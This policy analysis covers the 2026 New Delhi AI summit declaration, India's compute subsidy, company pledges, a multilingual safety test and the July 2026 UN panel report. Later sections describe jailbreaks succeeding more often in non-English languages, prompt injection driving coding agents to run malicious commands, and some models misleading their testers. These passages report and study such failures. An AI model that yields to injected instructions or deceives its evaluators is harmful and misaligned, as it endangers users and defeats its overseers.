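The text was nearly final before leaders met in New Delhi. The secretariat of the Council of the EU, where member states' governments meet, sent delegations a "revised" draft on 10 February, nine days before the date on the declaration. That draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the final version only in small corrections of grammar and spelling. It already contained the voluntary measures and the repeated "take note", and it did not address safety either.

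Two section titles suggest what changed before the Council circulated its draft on 10 February. The official guide of 8 February still used the working groups' names, "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment". In the draft, the corresponding sections were called "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment".

According to DGA Group, negotiators made a third change, renaming a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons". The consultancy also notes that "inclusivity", a central theme of Modi's speech, is missing from the final text, and believes that outside pressure softened some provisions. It cites no source for its account of the negotiations and does not say which government applied the pressure, but the two altered titles are consistent with its account.

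### How the text suited Washington

The United States had refused to sign in Paris, so winning its support was India's main diplomatic achievement. The American position on international rules had not changed, however. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, on 20 February. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He also accused the UN's Global Dialogue, which had not yet held its first meeting, of maintaining an atmosphere of fear.

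He told the audience in New Delhi that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". He gave no example of a safety rule that had done this. The rules discussed at earlier summits mostly concerned a few very large developers, and the US itself had led the 2024 UN resolution that treated safe AI as part of development. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, had just linked safety with inclusion in his foreword to the International AI Safety Report.

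Kratsios made a stronger argument about what holds poorer countries back, naming the cost of AI infrastructure and a shortage of people able to deploy it. He announced that four American agencies and a new World Bank fund would help pay for imports of American AI, and that technical volunteers from the Peace Corps would help governments use it. He described this as a route to sovereignty, in which a country adopts the best available components now while its own companies develop theirs.

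The speech also contained a probably unintended warning about that route. Kratsios reminded his hosts that President Trump had repealed an export rule under which the previous administration had placed India in a second tier of buyers. India had little say when one American president restricted its access or when the next restored it.

#### From Paris to New Delhi

The New Delhi declaration leaves out nearly everything that, according to CSIS, Washington had disliked in the Paris statement. It does not refer to the UN or use any form of the words "inclusive" or "diverse". The environment now appears mainly in a section on energy-efficient systems, which also save companies money. The governments promise to respect "national sovereignty" in one place and "national laws" in another.

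In *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, Nawar, an economist at Cairo University, argues that the US rejected the Paris statement because it could lead to supranational constraints, and accepted the New Delhi declaration because it stayed within voluntary coordination. The explanation for New Delhi is convincing, but the one for Paris is too strong, since the Paris statement was not binding either. Most of what the New Delhi declaration removed was subjects and institutions that the US disliked.

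Brookings is more hopeful, concluding that the Trump administration may be open to voluntary cooperation even while it opposes formal global rules. CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks the declaration was designed to win wide support, because playbooks and guiding principles create no hard expectations for anyone. Both can be true. Governments could use voluntary cooperation to agree on how to run a test, for example, but it would help little if a company refused to take one.

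Britain's signature is harder to explain. The New Delhi text contains nothing practical on global governance and only vague language on security, the two subjects on which Britain had found the Paris statement too weak.

In *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), published the same day as Kratsios's speech, the European Commission said the EU's endorsement would help strengthen global AI governance. DGA Group adds that the EU reportedly withheld support from some of the summit's initiatives because they duplicated work at the UN. The EU and the United States could endorse the declaration for opposite reasons, so it helped keep both in the talks but did not resolve their differences.

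### Who endorsed it

Press reports give different totals for the declaration's signatories because India kept collecting names. On Friday 20 February, Vaishnaw said that more than 70 had signed and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he told reporters, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. The government held the text back for a day to collect more signatures. On Saturday it announced 88 endorsements, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The figure of 86 in other accounts leaves out two international organisations.

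Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then signed the declaration, bringing the number of signatories to 91 by 24 February (Lokmat Times, *New Delhi declaration on AI Impact signatories reach 91*, 2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs now lists 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor rural areas.

The New Delhi declaration is the first summit declaration since Bletchley that both the United States and China have endorsed. Russia, Iran and Cuba also endorsed it. Of the 90 states on the list, 41 (46%) are low- and middle-income countries, compared with 31% in Paris. Twelve African countries endorsed it, up from seven in Paris, but their share of the list rose only from 12% to 13%. The African Union Commission, which signed in Paris, is not on the list.

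#### Who is missing

South Africa, Nigeria and Pakistan are not on the list. None of them seems to have publicly explained why, so any explanation is partly guesswork.

Pakistan's long conflict with India is the obvious explanation for its absence. The Times of India's *Delhi Declaration* also notes the absence of Taiwan, a leading chipmaker, but few governments recognise Taiwan as a state, and China was among the endorsers.

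South Africa was in a bitter dispute with the United States, which, according to Gillwald, had excluded it from the 2026 G20 and blacklisted its officials. The dispute might have made a text written with American approval less attractive to South Africa, but Iran and Cuba endorsed the text despite much older quarrels with the United States. South Africa and India are also both members of BRICS.

Nigeria's absence is the most surprising because it had signed the Bletchley Declaration and co-chaired one of India's working groups. It was the only co-chair that did not endorse the New Delhi declaration. CIPESA suggests that weak African support reflects either too little consultation or a mismatch between the agenda and African priorities. Too little consultation seems unlikely to explain a co-chair's absence. The section that came out of Nigeria's theme no longer has the word "inclusion" in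 its title, but there is no evidence that Nigeria stayed out because of this. The reason may have been paperwork, since other governments needed several more days to add their names.

### The reactions

#### Safety researchers

Companies made pledges, separate from the declaration, that cover data on how people use AI and tests in more languages. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had warned of existential danger before Bletchley, called it a good sign that companies had made any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

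Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that risks ranging from child safety to loss of control came up "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" but did not reach the official outcome. The company heads had given governments reason to discuss these risks. On 19 February, the date on the declaration, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and warned of the danger of a global totalitarian regime.

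*From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary from the digital policy research group DFRLab, criticises the declaration for lacking enforceable safety standards but adds that earlier summits were not set up to produce binding rules either. They aimed at practical results, such as Britain's safety institute. This is a good defence against critics who expected a treaty, but not against Brakel's criticism, because the Bletchley Declaration named the dangers without being binding.

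Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that companies build frontier systems in the United States, to a lesser extent in China, and practically nowhere else, so the rest of the world has little leverage. This could mean that the declaration's wording hardly matters. But both of those countries endorsed the New Delhi text. A sentence on loss of control or biological weapons would have had the endorsement of the two most important countries if Washington had accepted it, though it probably would not have, given Kratsios's speech.

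Others, including Singh et al. in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie collection of essays on the summit, thought the change of subject was right. They argue that it made development a legitimate purpose of cooperation on AI, when previously development had to wait until governments had dealt with safety. Developing countries had been saying much the same at the UN. The argument is a strong one for giving access equal standing with safety, though it does not require leaving safety out.

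#### Civil society in developing countries

The sharpest criticism came from James Görgen, a Brazilian public policy specialist, who wrote in CircleID's *AI* that the declaration contains nothing on technology transfer, the market power of the largest companies or payment for data taken from developing countries. He also objected that governments had dropped the UN from the text and adopted a multistakeholder model in which only those with billions of dollars can participate as equals. He compared this model to the bodies that run the internet's address system, which he believes companies gradually took over.

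According to Görgen, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil hesitated to sign because the text did not mention the UN or multilateralism. Görgen gives no source, and *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) repeats the claim, citing him. It fits Lula's speech, in which he said that when a few people control the algorithms and infrastructure, the result is domination rather than innovation.

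Görgen was even angrier about Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure the supply of chips and minerals, which India joined on 20 February. He argued that most countries had endorsed a set of principles, while a dozen had signed an agreement that would affect who obtains advanced chips. He conceded that staying out of Pax Silica may not harm Brazil in the short term, because members must align their export and security policies with those of the United States.

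India could answer that Brazil was doing much the same on a smaller scale. Dias reports that Lula signed a digital partnership and a minerals agreement with India during the visit, then discussed Brazil's hopes for new data centres with the head of Google. The US might also have refused to sign a declaration that gave the UN a central role, as it did in Paris. But its signature may have been worth little to Brazil, since the US promised it nothing by signing.

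African and Latin American groups were mostly doubtful rather than hostile. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) credits India with challenging the narrow agendas of earlier summits, but reports that experts questioned whether the declaration could change the direction of AI governance. *AI Impact Summit* (2026), from the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, asks what "welfare" and "happiness" meant in the summit's slogan, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". The governments had mentioned retraining but not the job losses that would make it necessary, and Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, was still waiting for a discussion of those losses and of AI's effects on artists.

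Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, was among the slogan's defenders. She said no credible summit in the West would have used it, and she liked that it made welfare and flourishing respectable subjects.

#### The Indian government

Vaishnaw called the summit "a grand success" and said the world had accepted Modi's vision of human-centred AI, including that AI resources should reach everyone in society (The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*). He had reason to be pleased with the list of signatories, because India had brought back the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, and kept China on board at a time when the two largest AI powers agreed on very little.

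"Accepted" overstates the text, however. The governments agreed that affordable access is important, but they only took note of the Charter meant to provide it. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* summarises a critique by Marília Maciel, a digital policy researcher, who finds that India broadened the debate but left many of its priorities to working groups and voluntary initiatives. She also worries that these initiatives duplicate existing ones. DFRLab found it striking that the governments mentioned neither the UN's scientific panel nor the Global Dialogue due that July. This left India's agenda with no formal link to the Dialogue, which every country can attend.

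The clearest gains were commercial. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology in India within two years. The two largest pledges came from Indian companies, but Reliance pledged its $110 billion over seven years and Adani its $100 billion by 2035, so the two-year figure looks optimistic. For most of the other developing countries on the list, the benefits depend on what governments and companies do with the voluntary initiatives.

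## New Delhi's programmes: shared computing, shared tools and tests in more languages

The New Delhi declaration left the practical work to voluntary initiatives, which governments and companies announced alongside it. Most of these offer advice, examples or testing tools. India's subsidised computing programme is far bigger, but only Indian users can apply. AI companies also promised to test their models in more languages, which matters for safety as well as access, because safeguards that work in English can fail in Kiswahili or Japanese.

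### What the working groups produced

| Output | What it offers | Who is behind it | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | A framework for widening access to AI resources | 25 countries and organisations | Released at the summit |
| Global AI Impact Commons | A website with examples of AI projects that worked | Working group led by India, Indonesia and the Netherlands | Online, with more than 80 examples at launch |
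| Trusted AI Commons | A collection of tests and good practice for safe AI | Working group led by India, Brazil and Japan | Not yet public in June 2026 |
| Guidance note on AI governance | A list of issues for national AI policies | The same group, with 22 countries in support | Released at the summit |
| Playbooks | Advice on workers' skills and on resilient infrastructure | The groups on human capital and resilience | Released at the summit |

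The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, lists the Charter, both Commons and the skills playbook among the summit's main results but gives no budget for any of them. It says the Charter commits nations to expand affordable access, which overstates a voluntary framework that only about a quarter of the declaration's endorsers have joined.

The Charter's central word, "diffusion", is also vague. Harvard's Ash Center points out that it could mean the number of people who use AI tools, the number of local entrepreneurs who build on them, or the share of the economy that AI has reached. Each meaning leads to different policies. A government could raise the number of users with cheap subscriptions to a foreign chatbot, but it would need computing power and engineers to raise the number of local entrepreneurs. Unless the Charter's supporters choose a measure, nobody will be able to tell whether it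 has worked.

#### The Global AI Impact Commons

The Impact Commons is more practical. Each entry follows the same format and sets out what a project achieved, who the partners were, and what money, technology and staff it needed. Singh et al. give the example of Adalat AI, an Indian non-profit whose system is used in courtrooms. African courts are now trying it. Its modest requirements and the common-law tradition these courts share with India have helped. An official in Ghana or Kenya can learn more from such an entry than from a general claim that AI improves public services.

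The collection is biased because it contains only successes. Singh et al. suggest adding projects that failed, including any that harmed users. The collection would then be useful for safety as well as purchasing, since a health ministry needs to know why a diagnostic system went wrong in clinics elsewhere. Singh et al. also warn that the site will soon be out of date without a permanent host, stable funding and regular checks on its entries.

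#### The Trusted AI Commons and the guidance note

Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI, described its results in a June interview (Singh and Ravindran, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, 2026). He said that developing countries lack the datasets and benchmarks they need to test AI for their own conditions. The Trusted AI Commons would collect the existing ones.

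However, the group did not receive enough money to develop anything new, so the Commons will begin as a repository that makes other people's work easier to find. Ravindran said that the organisers had started gathering material and would launch the repository soon, that India would probably host it, and that the OECD had agreed to feature its resources. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA all supported the idea, according to Ravindran, and any of them could easily afford to fund it.

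Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, argues that trust in AI depends on institutions and laws as well as technical tools. A regulator can download a benchmark for free, but still needs staff who can run it and the power to act on the result.

The guidance note partly addresses this by listing the issues a national AI policy should cover, including computing power, capacity-building and regulation. Ravindran said almost none of the 22 countries would have supported a more prescriptive text. He may well be right, but a country with few specialists still has to work out for itself what to require of, say, a hospital chatbot.

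Ravindran also rejects the criticism that the summit neglected safety. He estimates that more than 60% of its events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters, but that category is too broad to show much about safety. His better argument is that opening the conversation with a tiny chance of extinction would have been counterproductive in countries where AI could improve basic health care and schooling. That justifies starting with uses and adding safeguards as those uses spread, but the safeguards then need a budget too.

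#### The playbooks

The skills playbook accompanies voluntary principles on retraining workers. The infrastructure playbook supports principles on energy-efficient AI, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Both playbooks offer advice that governments don't have to follow.

India could be an early test of the advice on infrastructure. It has signed the principles on efficient AI, but Singh et al. find no binding sustainability requirements for its data centres, most of which are in five of its most water-stressed cities. The government's economic survey warned in 2026 that rapid expansion could put severe stress on power grids and groundwater.

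### India's subsidised computing

India's government funds access to computing through a national programme that is part of the IndiaAI Mission. The mission has a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.1 billion at 93 rupees to the dollar, roughly the rate in early 2026), according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. Nearly half the money is for computing.

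Private cloud companies bid to supply computing time, so the government did not have to build a giant data centre. Users apply through an official website, and the government pays part of the bill for approved projects. Fourteen companies were taking part when the technology minister reported to parliament, according to siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*. The IndiaAI Mission has also selected four start-ups to build large Indian models.

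The programme's original target was 10,000 chips. The journalist Akshita Singh (2026) reports in *India's AI compute race* that it offered more than 38,000 by June 2026. The government wants 100,000 by the end of the year, which would require adding more than 60,000 in six months.

*Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, reports that in February only 15,114 of about 40,000 chips were in use, by just over 300 users. The idle chips probably cost the government little, because the subsidy goes to approved projects. The figures of 38,000 and 40,000 chips, when cited as a measure of access, count the chips suppliers have offered rather than those in use.

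#### What a training job costs

Officials usually quote a price of ₹65 (70 cents) per chip per hour. This is an average across many kinds of chip and is probably the price after the subsidy. In March 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that the average bid was ₹115 and that it would pay 40% of eligible users' costs, which would leave those users paying ₹69.

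The more powerful chips cost more. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* lists eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips at ₹1,224 an hour in March 2026, or ₹153 each. It does not state whether IndiaAI has already deducted the subsidy. It probably has not, because E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company, had bid ₹139 for the same chip on a six-month reservation, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. E2E's *Simple GPU pricing that scales with your AI ambitions* lists an H100 at $3.99 an hour for ordinary customers.

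Suppose a team needs eight H100 chips for 25 days, or 4,800 chip-hours, to adapt an existing model to answer health questions in Telugu, a language of southern India.

| | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| India's programme, with a 40% subsidy | $0.99 | $4,700 |
| India's programme, without the subsidy | $1.65 | $7,900 |
| E2E's commercial price | $3.99 | $19,200 |

The subsidised team would pay about a quarter of the commercial price. The low bids account for about $11,300 of the saving and the subsidy for the other $3,200.

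A job of this size is enough to adapt a model but not to build a leading one, since it would use roughly a three-thousandth of the computing that Belfield estimates went into GPT-4. Many Indian companies only want to adapt or run existing models. A consultant told Akshita Singh that more than 60% of the start-ups asking for chips want them to run finished models, although training takes up about 80% of the hours.

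#### Who can use it

Researchers, students, start-ups, small businesses and government bodies can all apply if they meet the criteria in IndiaAI's *Are You Eligible?*. A researcher can qualify with 150 citations, or with five papers that have each been cited at least five times. A start-up needs official recognition, experience in AI, and either ₹5 million in annual revenue (about $54,000) or ₹10 million in funding. These criteria discourage waste, but they also favour established applicants over a new graduate with a good idea for a neglected language.

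Applicants then submit a technical plan, the impact they expect and an estimated bill. IndiaAI approves requests below 5,000 chip-hours automatically, so the Telugu team would narrowly avoid a review. A committee decides on larger requests once a month, and applicants may wait two to six weeks for an answer. Takshashila argues that the programme has replaced a financial barrier with an administrative one, which may explain some of the unused chips.

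Leases last only seven days, according to the same consultant, so the Telugu team would need four leases in a row and might lose its chips halfway through. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, says reliability is still a problem and many of the available chips are better suited to running models than training them. He also thinks that India spends too little on data, and that even 50,000 H100s would not make up for a small collection of text in Indian languages.

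#### Could a smaller country copy it?

A smaller country could copy the subsidy much more easily than the low prices. India has several cloud companies that own chips, and they had reason to bid low for a share of a large market. Togo or Malawi cannot hold such an auction alone.

The subsidy need not cost much. If 100 teams a year each ran a job like the Telugu one at E2E's commercial price, the total bill would be $1.9 million, and a government that paid 40% would spend less than $800,000. India has allocated much more, about ₹13.3 billion ($143 million) in subsidies, according to IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*. That is about 45 times Current AI's first round of grants.

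Takshashila's advice to India would suit a smaller country even better. It recommends giving users vouchers for any cloud provider that meets common technical standards, so that they get computing time at once and the government does not have to run its own portal. In return, users would publish the models and datasets they produce. A small country using vouchers would depend on foreign suppliers and pay them in dollars, but it could lower the price by inviting bids jointly with its neighbours.

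The vouchers work only where there are teams to use them. Rwanda or Ghana could probably find 100 such teams over a few years. A country with unreliable electricity and hardly any AI specialists would do better to spend the money on power and training first, as Guterres proposed for the UN's fund.

A government can also use a subsidy to gain some influence over safety by attaching conditions to it. IndiaAI could ask larger applicants how they will test a finished model in the languages its users speak, and a voucher scheme could exempt dangerous models from the requirement to publish. Subbarao would go further and give researchers who work on language technology and safety a basic allocation with very little paperwork.

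### What the companies promised

On 19 February, 13 developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group names 11 of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from North America, and BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket from India. No Chinese company is among the 11, although Chinese laboratories make many of the open-weight models that developing countries use. Ravindran said that two companies declined to sign, but did not name them.

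In New Delhi, the companies promised to publish information about how people use AI and to improve tests across languages and cultures. Fortune (2026) called these two pledges safety commitments, but they have little in common with the ones companies made in Seoul, which dealt with when to hold back a dangerous model.

#### Data on how people use AI

The companies will publish anonymised totals, directly or through international projects, as Kumar (2026) explains in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*. Governments could use the figures to see how AI is changing jobs and which skills people need. At present, a labour ministry that wants to know whether AI is taking over work in the country's call centres has to guess, while the companies have the evidence. Ravindran also considers this a safety matter, because he doesn't think AI is ready to do such jobs without people.

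According to The Asia Group, the data are due by the next summit. That summit will be in Geneva in June 2027, so no company had missed the deadline by the end of 2026. Microsoft has continued to publish its estimates of AI use by country since the New Delhi summit, but it began doing so before the pledge, and the estimates show how many people use AI rather than what they use it for. Each company can choose which figures to release, and has little reason to release any that suggest its product is replacing workers.

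#### Tests in more languages

In the pledge on languages, the companies agreed to work together on flexible tools and benchmarks, especially for languages and regions that existing tests cover poorly. They are expected to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme that began in the G7.

Several signatories had begun work that fit the pledge before they made it. At the time of the summit, Anthropic was improving its models in ten Indian languages, as The Decoder reported, and preparing local tests with three Indian organisations, including Adalat AI. Cohere presented open-weight models that cover more than 70 languages and can run on local devices.

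### What happens to safeguards outside English

A model that works badly in Kiswahili is less accessible to Kenyans, and if its safeguards also fail in Kiswahili, it is less safe for them to use. A criminal in London can exploit the same failure by typing a request in Kiswahili and translating the answer. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for tests in languages that few of their citizens speak.

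#### How the safety institutes tested it

The best evidence on this from governments comes from a joint test that Singapore's safety institute led in 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. Institutes or government offices from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea took part, so Kenya's membership of the network did involve it in practical testing.

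They chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The test went as follows:

1. The institutes took 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Some prompts were harmless.
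2. They translated the prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. A few languages, such as Cantonese, had only part of the set.
3. Singapore's institute put the prompts to both models.
4. A third AI model graded each answer as acceptable or not. An acceptable answer had to be relevant and must not help anyone do harm.
5. People who knew the language graded the answers as well, and their judgment counted if the two disagreed.

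#### Where the safeguards fell short

On average across the languages, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not reveal which model was which. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15%.

The models performed worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer to only about half of these prompts. The poor Kiswahili results are unsurprising because developers have relatively little text in it to train on, but they have plenty in Japanese and Korean. A government therefore cannot assume that a model is safe in a language just because the language is widely used. Nor can it assume that a model chosen by another country will suit its own people, because in Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some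 categories.

On privacy, the two models did about 8% and 14% worse in English than in the best of the other languages. In most languages, the safeguards for intellectual property were the strongest.

In several languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave some of the harmful instructions anyway. They also produced more nonsense in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. When a tester asked in Telugu about a man's family, one model switched between Telugu and English and invented a career for him as a film star. A model that answered a patient's question about a medicine this way would be useless and dangerous.

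#### How far automatic grading can be trusted

Companies would like AI to grade these tests, because it is much cheaper than hiring native speakers in dozens of languages. Vij and colleagues found that the automatic grader made a useful start but could not replace people. It disagreed with them on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Answers on which the grader and people disagreed |
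|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The most common cause of disagreement was answers that started with a warning. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The grader accepted the answer because it was factual and included a caution, but the human reviewer thought it helped someone invade the man's privacy.

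Errors of this kind make a model look safer than it is. A company that tested 50 languages with only an automatic grader could miss the failures that people found here and publish reassuring scores. Checking a sample of answers by hand in each language would cost more, but it would make the scores more reliable.

#### How much weight the results can bear

Both models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's products. The institutes mostly ran each test once and had few reviewers per language. They also merged the jailbreak prompts with instructions that a developer would normally keep separate, which may have made the jailbreak results look worse.

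Translation also caused problems. Canada's institute found that the software kept mixing Mandarin into its Cantonese, and some prompts referred to Japanese celebrities whom readers elsewhere would not recognise. Vij and colleagues recommend rewriting prompts for each culture instead of translating them literally.

The test method should remain useful after the results are out of date. The institutes put the test material into Moonshot, a free toolkit, so a ministry with a few native speakers could run the tests on a newer model.

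Evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem persists, and the UN's scientific panel reported a similar weakness. For many languages, there is hardly any way to check for such problems. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft Research review which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark.

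### How to make the language pledge count

Bhatia and colleagues welcome the New Delhi pledge as a massive step forward, but note that it is not binding and could become a box-checking exercise. As Kumar and The Asia Group describe the pledge, the companies named no languages and set no minimum score. Only the data on AI use come with a deadline. A company could test its model in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, but not in Hausa, and still say it had kept the pledge.

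Ravindran concedes that the organisers kept the commitments light, but thinks it is still worth having the big companies on record as paying attention to developing countries. He may not have been able to get more, since two companies refused even these terms. But the signatories could easily add detail now. Each could list the languages it officially supports and publish how its safeguards in each one compare with those in English, using the method from the joint test.

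A test's questions matter as much as its language. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries. A health test translated from English might include no questions about it, so a model could pass without being safe for Indian patients. It is better to write the test with people who know the setting. For the Samiksha tests, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project worked with Indian community health workers, who knew which words patients use and how long an answer they want.

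Bhatia and colleagues also want independent testing, because companies that open their models to researchers can still choose whom to admit. They ask companies to protect good-faith outside testers from legal threats, and to publish detailed results and the changes they make in response.

Some people in developing countries could do this work. At the summit, 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a network for trustworthy AI, which the IndiaAI Mission has endorsed but no government backs. Singh et al. suggest a larger institution, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, that would audit models for countries unable to do so themselves. Setting it up would take years and a great deal of money. It would be much quicker and cheaper to pay native speakers to grade a few hundred answers in Hausa or Quechua, and they would do it better than laboratory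 staff in California.

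## Geneva, July 2026: the UN science panel and the first Global Dialogue

Less than five months after governments left the UN out of the New Delhi declaration, most of the countries that had endorsed it sent delegations to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a week after a new UN science panel published its first report. Developing countries, which no host could exclude from this forum, used it mainly to ask for skills, money and computing power.

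The General Assembly created both bodies by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Dialogue brings governments, companies, researchers and civil society together once a year. Neither can make binding rules. The Dialogue's mandate has included access from the start, and the United Nations lists open AI models, computing skills in developing countries and gaps in capacity among the subjects for discussion.

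### Who sits on the panel

The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call and an independent review. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. At the Assembly in September 2025, the American delegation had already criticised the UN's role and rejected centralised governance of AI, as NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports. The objection to centralised governance would apply more to a regulator than to this panel, whose members report on evidence and do not prescribe policy.

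Seventeen of the panel's 40 members come from low- and middle-income countries, including eight from Africa. The United States, China and Germany have two each. All members serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the summits' International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Another member, Balaraman Ravindran, led India's working group on safe and trusted AI. The UN and the summits therefore share some people, although they have no formal link.

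The UN panel covers much more than the summits' report does, including jobs, schools, farming and human rights. The panel wrote its preliminary report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and plans to update it with short briefs on particular subjects.

### What the panel found

#### Danger

The United Nations panel is most worried that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to test it. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Some models also mislead the people testing them. The panel finds that there are not yet reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

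It is especially concerned about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Attackers have gotten widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documents and code the agents read. A ministry that gives an agent access to its records therefore has to worry about what the agent reads as well as who uses the agent.

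The panel's account of cybersecurity shows how safety and access can conflict. In 2026, new models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, including several that human reviewers had missed for decades. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With help from such models, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers could use the same ability, so AI companies gave these models only to selected organisations.

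That precaution makes sense, and everyone who updates Firefox benefits from the repairs. But a bank in Accra cannot use the models to check its own software, while an attacker may eventually get hold of something similar. The panel says fair access to such tools is becoming a matter for international policy.

Other harms are already widespread. The panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes.

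#### Unequal capacity

The panel distinguishes between having access to AI and benefiting from it. It says productivity and jobs change only after a technology becomes available, people and organisations adopt it, and it spreads through the economy. Access is an early step and creates no economic value by itself. For example, to benefit from an AI tool, a clinic also needs good data, trained staff and a way to fit the tool into its work.

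A trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye shows why the design matters. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, and those with a tutor that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later test, however, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI. The guided tutor reduced this harm. A school system that bought the cheaper or more familiar product could widen access to AI but leave its students worse at mathematics.

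Local adaptation can also help. An AI assistant in one national health app was right in 93% of first-line patient assessments, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product.

The panel lists three things countries need in order to shape AI: infrastructure, talent, and officials who can understand and regulate the technology. It suggests regional safety institutes, computing credits for local developers, and coalitions of countries that pool their money, data and energy. It also says Guterres's proposed global fund may help, but does not estimate the cost of any of these measures.

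Most economic studies of AI cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, and the panel warns that their findings may not apply where two-thirds of the world's workers live. UN News (2026) reports that Guterres nevertheless told governments at the launch, "do not wait".

### What the consultation shows

The organisers began consulting governments and others in January 2026 and received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The question they answered does not support the broader conclusion that governments want access and everyone else wants safety.

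On the form, which the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) reproduces in its submission, respondents could choose up to four themes as priorities "for urgent action and active engagement by your entity", so they could choose both capacity-building and safety. For example, if 80 of 100 governments chose capacity-building and 78 chose safety, capacity-building would come first even though almost as many governments wanted urgent action on safety.

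The wording matters too, because respondents had to say where they themselves would be active, and training officials or building data centres is more obviously a government's job than a charity's. A government may also consider safety urgent but leave it to countries that have the experts.

Civil society also cares about capacity, and the ranking does not show otherwise. The coalition, a civil-society group, asked for practical ways to finance capacity in poorer countries. The Global South Alliance's *GSA Written submission to the UNGD* (2026) called for a system to track the money and a plan for programmes in each country.

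The result shows a difference in emphasis between governments and most of the other groups that replied. It also gives diplomats a reason to treat capacity-building as a main subject of AI governance. There was broad support for continuing the process after July, with more than 500 submissions asking for this.

### Two days in Geneva

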